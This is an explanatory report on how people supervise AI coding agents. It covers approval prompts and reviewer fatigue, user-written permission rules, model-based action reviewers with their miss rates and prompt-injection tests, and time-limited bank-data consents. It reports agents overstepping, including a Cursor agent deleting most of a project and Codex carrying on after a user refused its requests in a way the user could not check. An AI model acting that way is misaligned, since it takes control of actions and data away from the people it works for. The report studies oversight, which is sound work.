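People mostly gave reasons for interrupting that had to do with steering the work. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons.

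Developers give similar reasons for interrupting their agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may simply be less common than misunderstandings.

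Interrupting an agent also works only when the harm takes time. A user can stop an agent ten minutes into a bad redesign, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it. Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops or the user stops it. In January 2026, however, one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch the screen for that long.

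Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may interrupt less because the default settings at the time already made them approve each action. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, since a user can run the code and see whether it works.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom also take more precautions, as one would expect if experienced users were making up for automatic approval with closer attention elsewhere. Those who reported giving more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of the whole sample said they logged or audited what their agents did, so few could reconstruct a session they hadn't watched.

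### Reviewing the finished code

A programmer may also catch a mistake after the agent has finished. In many software projects, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added to the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews in public projects over about seven months of 2025.

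The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten stages. From the first stage to the last, the share of reviews approving the agents' pull requests rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share formally asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The other reviews contained comments without a decision. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first stage and 0.79 in the last.

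Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of people became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest stayed the same. The typical wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this increase comes more from longer queues than from slower reading.

The reviewers may have become less careful through habituation, or the code may have improved. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before. But reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better, so they would comment less even if they read just as carefully.

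The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same months, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code. However, better agents would also widen the gap in approval rates between agent-written and human-written code.

The number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. This is stronger evidence for habituation, since an updated agent should improve the code for new and experienced reviewers alike. It isn't conclusive either, because experienced reviewers who also assign the work may have learned which tasks an agent does well.

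Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by planting known faults in some pull requests and counting how many of them reviewers find, much as airports test screeners with fake bombs and guns. The study shows that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience with it, but without such a test it can't show how many faults they miss.

### Why developers stop reading

Developers' own accounts support both explanations. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice or admit such a change.

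In the interviews, one practitioner said they had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another felt that answering every request defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third did read the requests and found it exhausting.

Some developers read approval prompts less closely because they have limited what the agent can damage. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. Others kept backups or used a system that let them restore earlier versions of the code. In these cases, approving quickly may be justified neglect, at least for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox or can be undone.

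Developers also give more attention to requests that look risky. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the risk visible. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains.

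Users who refuse a request may still have to watch what the agent does next, which makes reading the prompt less useful. One interviewee, a programmer, refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but continued the task. The programmer felt that Codex had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected them.

Salerno and colleagues warn vendors against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people approve out of tiredness and hurry. A tool that learned from its user's clicks might treat approvals made in a rush to meet a deadline as a request to stop showing prompts. Hospital systems that suppress alerts a doctor tends to ignore carry the same risk.

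Being careful in general doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, and their difference from the other developers could be due to chance. A developer can read every line of the finished program and still miss a command that copied a password file, because the command doesn't appear in the code.

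Developers who knew about the dangers of agents didn't review their actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The knowledge probably didn't make them careless, since people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. However, the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

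Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, reported more care with destructive commands and sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All the survey answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. The survey is better evidence of which habits occur together than of how common they are.

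### When files are lost or leaked

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports include overwritten work, deleted folders and leaked passwords, as well as some security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. Among the cases where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved damage that was at least partly permanent.

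The researchers linked 80 reports (28%) to automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 reports, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effect clear. At least one of these failures of user review contributed to 105 reports. A report could have several causes, and the researchers more often found one in the AI model (168 reports) or in the software that runs it and is supposed to restrain it (218).

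These counts don't measure how much riskier automatic approval is. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in 2026, so a share near 28% might appear even if skipping prompts made no difference. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and many people who lose files never post about it. Some users who switched off prompts may also have been working in a sandbox, where accidents do little harm.

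One of the reports shows how a permission can cause damage after the user no longer needs it. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

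## Two replacements for the approval prompt: rules set in advance and review by a model

Two designs are meant to replace frequent approval prompts. In one, the owner writes rules, such as "never delete anything", before the agent starts work. In the other, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, and the owner sees only the exceptions.

### Four rules for a simulated day

Ting Yan tested the first design in August 2026 for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, or reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip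 budget.

Thirty-four people approved or refused every action by hand. Another 35 first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and under "ask" the assistant still stopped for approval every time. For the remaining 44, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The model never blocked an action, so its results are weak evidence about the model reviewers in current coding agents, which do block actions.

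| | Approved every action | Model passed on doubtful actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). As a result, about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through in a single day. The rule writers also blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by the model, but that gap is less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% but didn't clearly save time, because participants had to write them first.

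### Why the rules decided so little

The 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four categories. Only the other 26 rules settled the decision in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow".

The 35 rule-writers faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

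Being asked again can't explain the gap by itself, since the manual group was asked about everything. But the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the manual group. At the manual group's rate, about 80 of the 199 actions would have run instead of 133, and the rule-writers would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the manual group.

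It is unclear why they approved more. People who wrote "never" for a category no longer saw prompts for it, which may have left more permissive people to answer them. This makes the two approval rates hard to compare, but it can't explain the 20-point gap in overall blocking, which includes automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that the limits were already in place and judged individual requests less strictly. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the difference.

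Their rules were also weaker than their stated preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they wanted the assistant to do in two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them. Rule-writers were later prompted about 56 overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

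Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the day's goals required, and "always allow spending" would have let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients and asking about new ones. But coarse categories explain only part of the preference for "ask". Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task, yet only 10 people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance what would happen that day, and neither can anyone who sets up a real agent.

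The experiment took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether people would improve their rules over months or forget them. It also involved no real money or messages. Its definition of overreach covers some harmless actions. For example, 88% of the manual group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many real owners would welcome.

Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random either. Yan initially assigned people to all three groups at random, but put all later recruits in the rule-writing group to bring its numbers up. Among the 94 initial recruits who remained after exclusions, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less than the manual group. The late recruits therefore don't explain the result, although this comparison includes only 16 rule-writers.

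The ranking could reverse for an owner who pays no attention. Someone who approved every prompt would block nothing under the manual system, while the "never" rules these participants wrote would still have stopped 31 of 245 overreach actions (13%). The share is small because so few people chose "never".

A real agent also needs a way to tell which of its tools fall under the owner's rules. In the experiment, the researcher sorted the actions by hand. A separate prototype used an AI model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered and blocked 4% of those they shouldn't have. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use because the test set deliberately included many ambiguous tools. An owner who writes a firm rule in plain language may still be relying on a model to interpret it.

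### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic illustrates the need for auto mode, Claude Code's form of model review, with the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and copies can exist on both the user's computer and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out a group by name and tried to delete them.

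Under auto mode, the first step would pass without review because listing branches changes nothing. Claude Code also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. The user's own narrow allow rules still apply. Most actions fall into one of these groups and never reach the reviewer.

The deletion would go to the reviewer, which has two stages in the March 2026 design. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "yes" or "no" on whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Here the reviewer would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

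The agent then receives the refusal and instructions to look for a safer way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended run ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation in late November, such a run now continues without the blocked action. False alarms therefore no longer leave owners with a half-finished job, but the change also removes a stop that worked without anyone watching.

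The reviewer judges whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help with the task. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name, the reviewer should block it because the user never named that job.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain an attacker's instructions, and uses a separate scan to warn the agent about such instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving the extra text in, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. But without that text, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

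### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic published error rates for the two stages in March. It measured them on 10,000 real, harmless actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak sensitive data.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

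The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the filter correctly flagged. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 17, and the two stages together would block about one. Anthropic accepted missing more overreach so that people could leave the agent running.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer may miss such unnoticed cases more or less often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but inferred too much permission from something the user said.

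Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Few people seem to be that careful, since paid testers in the company's later study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also found that the testers' block rate fell as sessions went on, while the model reviewer's stayed flat. But a model's mistakes may be more alike than people's, so if it misreads a certain kind of request, it could do so for every owner who relies on it.

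The August announcement also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, such as leaking a company's entire source code. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

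Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the best available evidence from real work, because the users were working on their own projects and had something to lose, but it is much weaker than a randomised trial.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the overall rates of serious harm are unknown without the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. The manual sessions would include 63 cases of serious harm and the auto sessions 72, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged more manual sessions instead, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

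The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Mistakes in sessions like his can do more damage, so manual approval could show more serious harm than auto mode even if it caught just as many harmful actions.

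Many users had also saved broad allow rules, so some sessions counted as manual approval may have run their most powerful commands without a prompt. The comparison therefore reflects how people actually use manual mode, which is what matters for most owners, but it doesn't show that a model is safer than an attentive person.

Outside tests have also found attacks and actions that automated review misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks for Anthropic, which used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Yan cites another test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what deliberately ambiguous instructions allowed.

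### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox. By default, the agent can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no internet access. To go beyond those limits, it has to ask for approval, and Auto-review answers instead of the user.

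In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, the agent took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox, where nothing needed approval. Auto-review checked the other 720 and approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who therefore saw three prompts instead of 720.

An owner would probably read each prompt more carefully if 10,000 actions produced three prompts instead of 720, especially if those three usually concerned something important. But nobody has yet shown that owners answer such rare prompts well, and airport screening suggests that people also miss problems when those are rare.

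Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved. It therefore rarely gets in the way, but some of those users may have clicked through without reading, so the approvals weren't necessarily right. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible deletions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 83% that auto mode caught in March, because the cases were different and invented ones may be more obvious than real ones.

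The companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The extra context could help it tell whether an action makes sense, but it also exposes the reviewer to more text that might mislead it.

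Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews within the same turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but this covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry knowing that the user approved it. Unlike clicking "don't ask again", overruling a refusal therefore grants no standing permission.

Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review is not a security guarantee and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It also doesn't review actions inside the sandbox. Like auto mode's exemption for edits within a project, this relies on the owner being able to recover from a bad edit. A programmer with version control usually can, but someone who lets an agent edit a folder of family documents may have no earlier copy.

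Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by testing whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could make an agent cause harm. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer. Nearly all of the protection came from the Claude models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

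### The vendor chooses for owners who don't

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on March 24 as a preview for the Team plan, where an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It became available to all users on July 10. On August 14, less than five months after the preview was announced, it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026).

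According to Anthropic, users who had never set a starting mode received a notice, and their new sessions began in auto mode. Users who had set a different mode might see one question about switching, and if they declined, they kept their setting. Nothing changed for people on teams whose administrator had fixed the mode.

Enterprise customers and programmers who pay for Claude by usage kept the old default at first, so that administrators could review the change. By late November, current versions started in auto mode for them too. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, sessions still start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

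This preserves explicit choices but doesn't distinguish contented users from inattentive ones. Before August, a careful programmer who wanted to approve every action had no reason to save that preference, because Claude Code already worked that way. Anthropic's system would have switched this person along with everyone who had never thought about the setting. The programmer could read the notice and switch back with a keystroke, but in a terminal the notice appears only once, and someone in a hurry could easily miss it.

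The switch probably helped many inattentive users. Those who approved nearly everything gained a reviewer that refuses some actions. Those who had forgotten about rules that let the agent run any program gained a check on such commands. Neither group had to look at their settings to get this protection, and the same was true of Swedish savers who got a riskier pension fund.

They would have ended up with the new default through the same inattention even if it had been worse. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Anthropic says auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes, though that increase may partly reflect which users chose auto mode. The company also stopped charging individual and Team customers for the reviewer's checks,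 which removed one reason to turn the reviewer off.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that the change would spread beyond programming. Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic had previously called the manual mode "Ask before acting" in the version of Claude that works in Chrome.

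By then, the apps could do many things that version control can't undo. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that, from July, Claude could send email and manage calendar events through Microsoft 365 if an organisation had enabled it, and that scheduled tasks could run with all the user's devices switched off. Yet the safety figures in the August announcement are specifically for Claude Code. A reviewer that recognises a dangerous deletion may be worse at recognising an email that the user would regret.

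Some experienced users had already made that distinction. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages or emails to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, made a similar change, and colleagues there ban the most dangerous commands. These users combine a model reviewer with a few firm rules. The rules in Yan's experiment suggest that most owners would write few firm ones, and an owner who never opens the settings wouldn't write any.

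OpenAI made the opposite decision about its default. *权限*, a Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" as the starting mode for most tasks. To use Auto-review in the ChatGPT desktop app, a user first has to enable it in the settings, which adds it to a menu. The user then has to select "Approve for me" from that menu, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The checks are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, so cost doesn't explain why they would leave the feature off.

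Two owners who never touch their settings can therefore get different oversight. With Claude Code, a model reviews the agent's riskier actions, while with Codex the owner has to answer the prompts. This difference doesn't reflect how careful the owners are or how much they have to lose.

The vendor also keeps changing the reviewer after the owner has come to rely on it. Since the summer, Anthropic has added new kinds of blocked action in several updates, including attempts to use a computer's own credentials. It can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions then start with manual approval. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended run, but Anthropic removed that stop. An owner who set up such a run in March and relied on the stop would have to read the documentation to learn of the change.

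## Bank-data consents that lapse unless renewed

A model reviewer can block a harmful action, but it doesn't withdraw a permission that the owner has forgotten. Under European and UK rules, permissions to access bank data once lapsed every 90 days unless the user renewed them, and the dispute over those rules produced some of the few available figures on what happens when permissions expire automatically.

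Under open banking, a customer can let an outside app read their bank account. For example, a budgeting app may collect transactions from several banks, or an accounting program may keep a small firm's books up to date. The app's provider needs a regulator's approval and can't use this standing permission to make payments.

### Ninety days at a time

The 90-day limit began as part of an exemption from a stricter rule. EU law requires "strong customer authentication" whenever someone looks at their account online, even through an app. They must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA) feared that checking every time would make these apps unviable, so it wrote an exemption, as its *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) explains. A bank could skip the check if the app read only the balance and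 the last 90 days of transactions, and if the customer had authenticated for the first connection and at least every 90 days since.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also wanted the limit to make customers reconsider whether to keep sharing their data. Its guidance appears in *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper from Open Banking, the body that developed the UK's technical standards.

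To renew, the customer went from the app to the bank, logged in with both forms of proof, and returned to the app. The bank then started a new 90-day period. Each pairing of an app and a bank had its own period, and authenticating for a payment didn't restart it. Someone with two apps, each connected to four banks, would have had eight connections to renew, or about 32 renewals a year.

If the customer did nothing, the bank stopped giving the app new data, but the app could keep the transactions it had already collected. Customers who renewed late sometimes had to set up the service again and re-categorize any transactions they had already sorted.

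Banks didn't have to use the exemption, and some required customers to log in every time an app requested data. Apps that updated in the background could hardly work with those banks, and one trade association reported that such apps lost nearly all the customers who banked there.

### How many customers dropped out

Most of the figures come from companies that wanted the rule changed. FDATA, a trade association for financial technology firms, collected data from a sample of firms in 2020 and presented it in its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*. TrueLayer, which sells open-banking connections, gives a figure in *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access*.

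| Published by | Who supplied the figure | Loss at each 90-day renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Open Banking | One app provider | About 13% of active customers |
| FDATA | A sample of firms | 13% to 65%, typically 20% to 40% |
| EBA | Three unnamed trade associations | Up to 50%; 20% to 40%; 13% to 65% |
| TrueLayer | "Many businesses" | Above 50% on average |

These figures may not be independent. FDATA's submission contains two of the three ranges that the EBA attributes to separate associations. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement* reports that the FCA also cited one trade association's figure of a 20% to 40% loss, which may be the same figure again.

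At the lowest rate, an app would lose 13% of its remaining customers at each renewal and keep 57% of its original customers after a year of four renewals. If it lost 40% each time, it would keep 13%. Losses would probably slow as the less interested customers left, although FDATA reports another sharp fall at the second renewal.

Apps also lose customers without any renewal rule. One firm told FDATA it had lost just under 7% of its customers per quarter before open banking and 44% afterwards, with no change in its business model. This suggests the rule caused most of the loss, but faulty bank connections, which FDATA also blames, may have caused some of it.

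Some respondents to the EBA's consultation argued that customers were leaving because they no longer wanted the apps. Data from another of FDATA's firms help to test this by showing who came back. Out of every 100 customers, about 27 renewed when the 90 days ran out, and 40 reconnected later. More than half of the other 33 still logged in to the app afterwards, so only about 16 neither reconnected nor logged in again.

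At this firm, about 73 connections lapsed, and about 57 of them belonged to people who later returned to the app. A few may have logged in only to close their account, and FDATA had an incentive to choose a firm that supported its case. Still, the lapse seems to have interrupted far more people who wanted the service than people who had abandoned it.

The lapse worked as it should for the 16 who disappeared. Without it, the app could have kept collecting their transactions up to four times a day, and they would have had to remember the app to stop this.

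### Clients who gave their accountants a bank login

Small businesses had particular trouble with renewals, because the person who had to log in was often not the one using the data. FDATA describes a cloud accounting firm's 2020 survey of nearly 500 bookkeepers and accountants. Of these, 97% spent time chasing clients to renew, and 83% said their clients weren't familiar with the process. About 77% frequently had to work with out-of-date records because a client hadn't renewed.

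Some clients suggested adding the accountant as a user on their bank account, so that the accountant could log in for them. Others reportedly preferred to share their own login details. Either arrangement may give the accountant more power than the original connection, which only let a program read transactions, and may not expire after 90 days. A rule meant to limit access can therefore lead people to grant broader access for longer. The evidence comes from accountants' reports of what their clients said, so it is unclear how often this happened.

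### The UK moves the question into the app

The FCA announced a new approach in *PS21/19*, a policy statement published on 29 November 2021. The law firm Linklaters explains that from 26 March 2022, customers no longer had to authenticate with their bank every 90 days, and the apps had four months to start reconfirming consent themselves. According to Vixio's *AISPs Win As FCA Changes SCA Rules* (2021), the app must ask customers at least every 90 days whether they want to continue, but they don't need to prove their identity again.

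The permission can still lapse. SaasAnt's *UK vs EU Open Banking Consent* (2025), a software vendor's guide, says UK customers typically renew it about every 90 days, and that data imports stop if they don't.

The change had wide support. Only three of the 90 responses to the FCA's proposal opposed removing the bank login, according to its *Regulator Assessment* (2021). The FCA didn't estimate how many customers the apps would keep as a result, because it knew of no data that would allow this.

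The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, accepted that 90 days might be too short but wanted to extend the period to six months or a year rather than end the bank login requirement. It argued that a cut-off protects inactive customers and those less comfortable with technology. It also wanted banks to send reminders every 90 days, saying which data was being shared and how to stop sharing it.

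Under the old rule, the bank enforced the lapse by cutting off an app that might compete with it, and FDATA complained that this gave banks control over their rivals. Under the new rule, the app has to stop its own access when a customer doesn't answer, although it would benefit from continuing. The app also designs the question, and can make "yes" much easier to choose than "no".

### The EU doubles the interval

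The EBA kept the bank login but extended the period to 180 days. It also stopped banks from requiring the login more often unless they have good reason to suspect fraud or unauthorised access. The new rules have applied since 25 July 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022), and SaasAnt's guide describes the same interval in September 2025.

Respondents to the consultation disagreed about how long the period should be. Some wanted to keep 90 days because a customer may be unable to reach an app to withdraw consent, or the app may ignore the request. Others wanted a year or even two. The EBA thought that moving from 90 to 180 days would increase the risk of fraud only insignificantly.

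If customers stop wanting an app at random times, the app keeps unwanted access for an average of 45 days under a 90-day limit, 90 days under a 180-day limit, and about six months under yearly renewal. Without a limit, unwanted access can last for years, as the oldest app links did in Balash and colleagues' study of Google accounts.

One respondent proposed replacing the lapse with a reminder every 180 days. Apps would tell customers which connections were active and offer an easy way to end them, but access would continue if the customer ignored the message. This would have kept the service running for people who wanted it and forgot to renew, but it would also have left forgotten connections open. The EBA said it couldn't adopt the idea because the underlying law requires authentication.

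### The American one-year limit

The United States chose a longer period. Under a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised in October 2024, an app could collect a customer's bank data for up to a year before needing a new authorisation. Without one, it would have to stop collecting data and generally stop using or keeping what it already had, unless it still needed that data to provide the service. This goes further than the European lapse, which only cuts off new data.

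The limit has never taken effect. After the CFPB began reconsidering the rule, a federal court put the compliance dates on hold on 29 October 2025, according to the agency's *Personal financial data rights*. The court was still blocking enforcement when the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026 (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026).

In August 2026, the CFPB sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The agency had not yet published the proposal's contents, so it was unclear whether the one-year limit would remain.

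### When the thing that lapses is health insurance

When a budgeting app's access to bank data lapses, the result is mostly an inconvenience. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is an example where people can lose something they badly need.

States normally check each year whether members still qualify. During the pandemic, the federal government gave states extra money if they kept people enrolled. That condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states began checking everyone again.

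By September 2024, states had removed more than 25 million people and renewed more than 56 million, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. States removed about 69% of those 25 million, or roughly 17 million people, for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form, without establishing that they no longer qualified. Some would have failed the check anyway, and others had found insurance elsewhere and had no reason to reply.

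But many still needed the coverage. In early 2024, KFF surveyed adults who had lost Medicaid and found that 47% were enrolled again and nearly a quarter were uninsured. The 47% is close to the share of FDATA's non-renewing customers who later logged in, but a gap in health insurance can leave someone without medicine or with a large hospital bill.

States could also renew people's insurance without asking them anything. They first checked existing records, such as wage data and applications for food assistance, and sent a form only if those records didn't settle whether a person still qualified. About three in five renewals happened this way, so roughly 34 million people kept their coverage without doing anything.

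Automatic checks can also make mistakes on a large scale. Some states' systems checked whole households instead of individuals. Children often qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, but a child could lose coverage if the records didn't show that everyone in the household qualified and a parent didn't return a form. In September 2023, federal officials announced that nearly 500,000 people who had lost coverage because of this error, many of them children, would regain it.

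The Consumer Panel wanted consents to lapse partly to protect people who find technology difficult. Many of them would probably also struggle with a renewal form, so a lapse can protect them from unwanted data sharing but also harm them by ending something they need.

### When a lapse is worth the interruption

The case for a lapse is that it ends forgotten access even if the owner never looks. The case against it is that a valued service ends in the same way, because an owner's silence looks the same in both cases. Let u be the share of permissions that nobody wants any more, H the average harm that ending one of them prevents, m the share of wanted permissions whose owners miss the renewal, and C the average cost of an interruption. Leaving aside the time that people spend on renewals, a lapse does more good than harm if

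u × H > (1 − u) × m × C

At the firm where 16 in 100 customers disappeared and 57 returned after an interruption, the condition becomes 0.16 × H > 0.57 × C. To meet it, leaving a forgotten connection open would have to do about three and a half times as much harm as an interruption. That seems plausible for an app that might leak someone's financial history, but less so for one that warns them before they go overdrawn.

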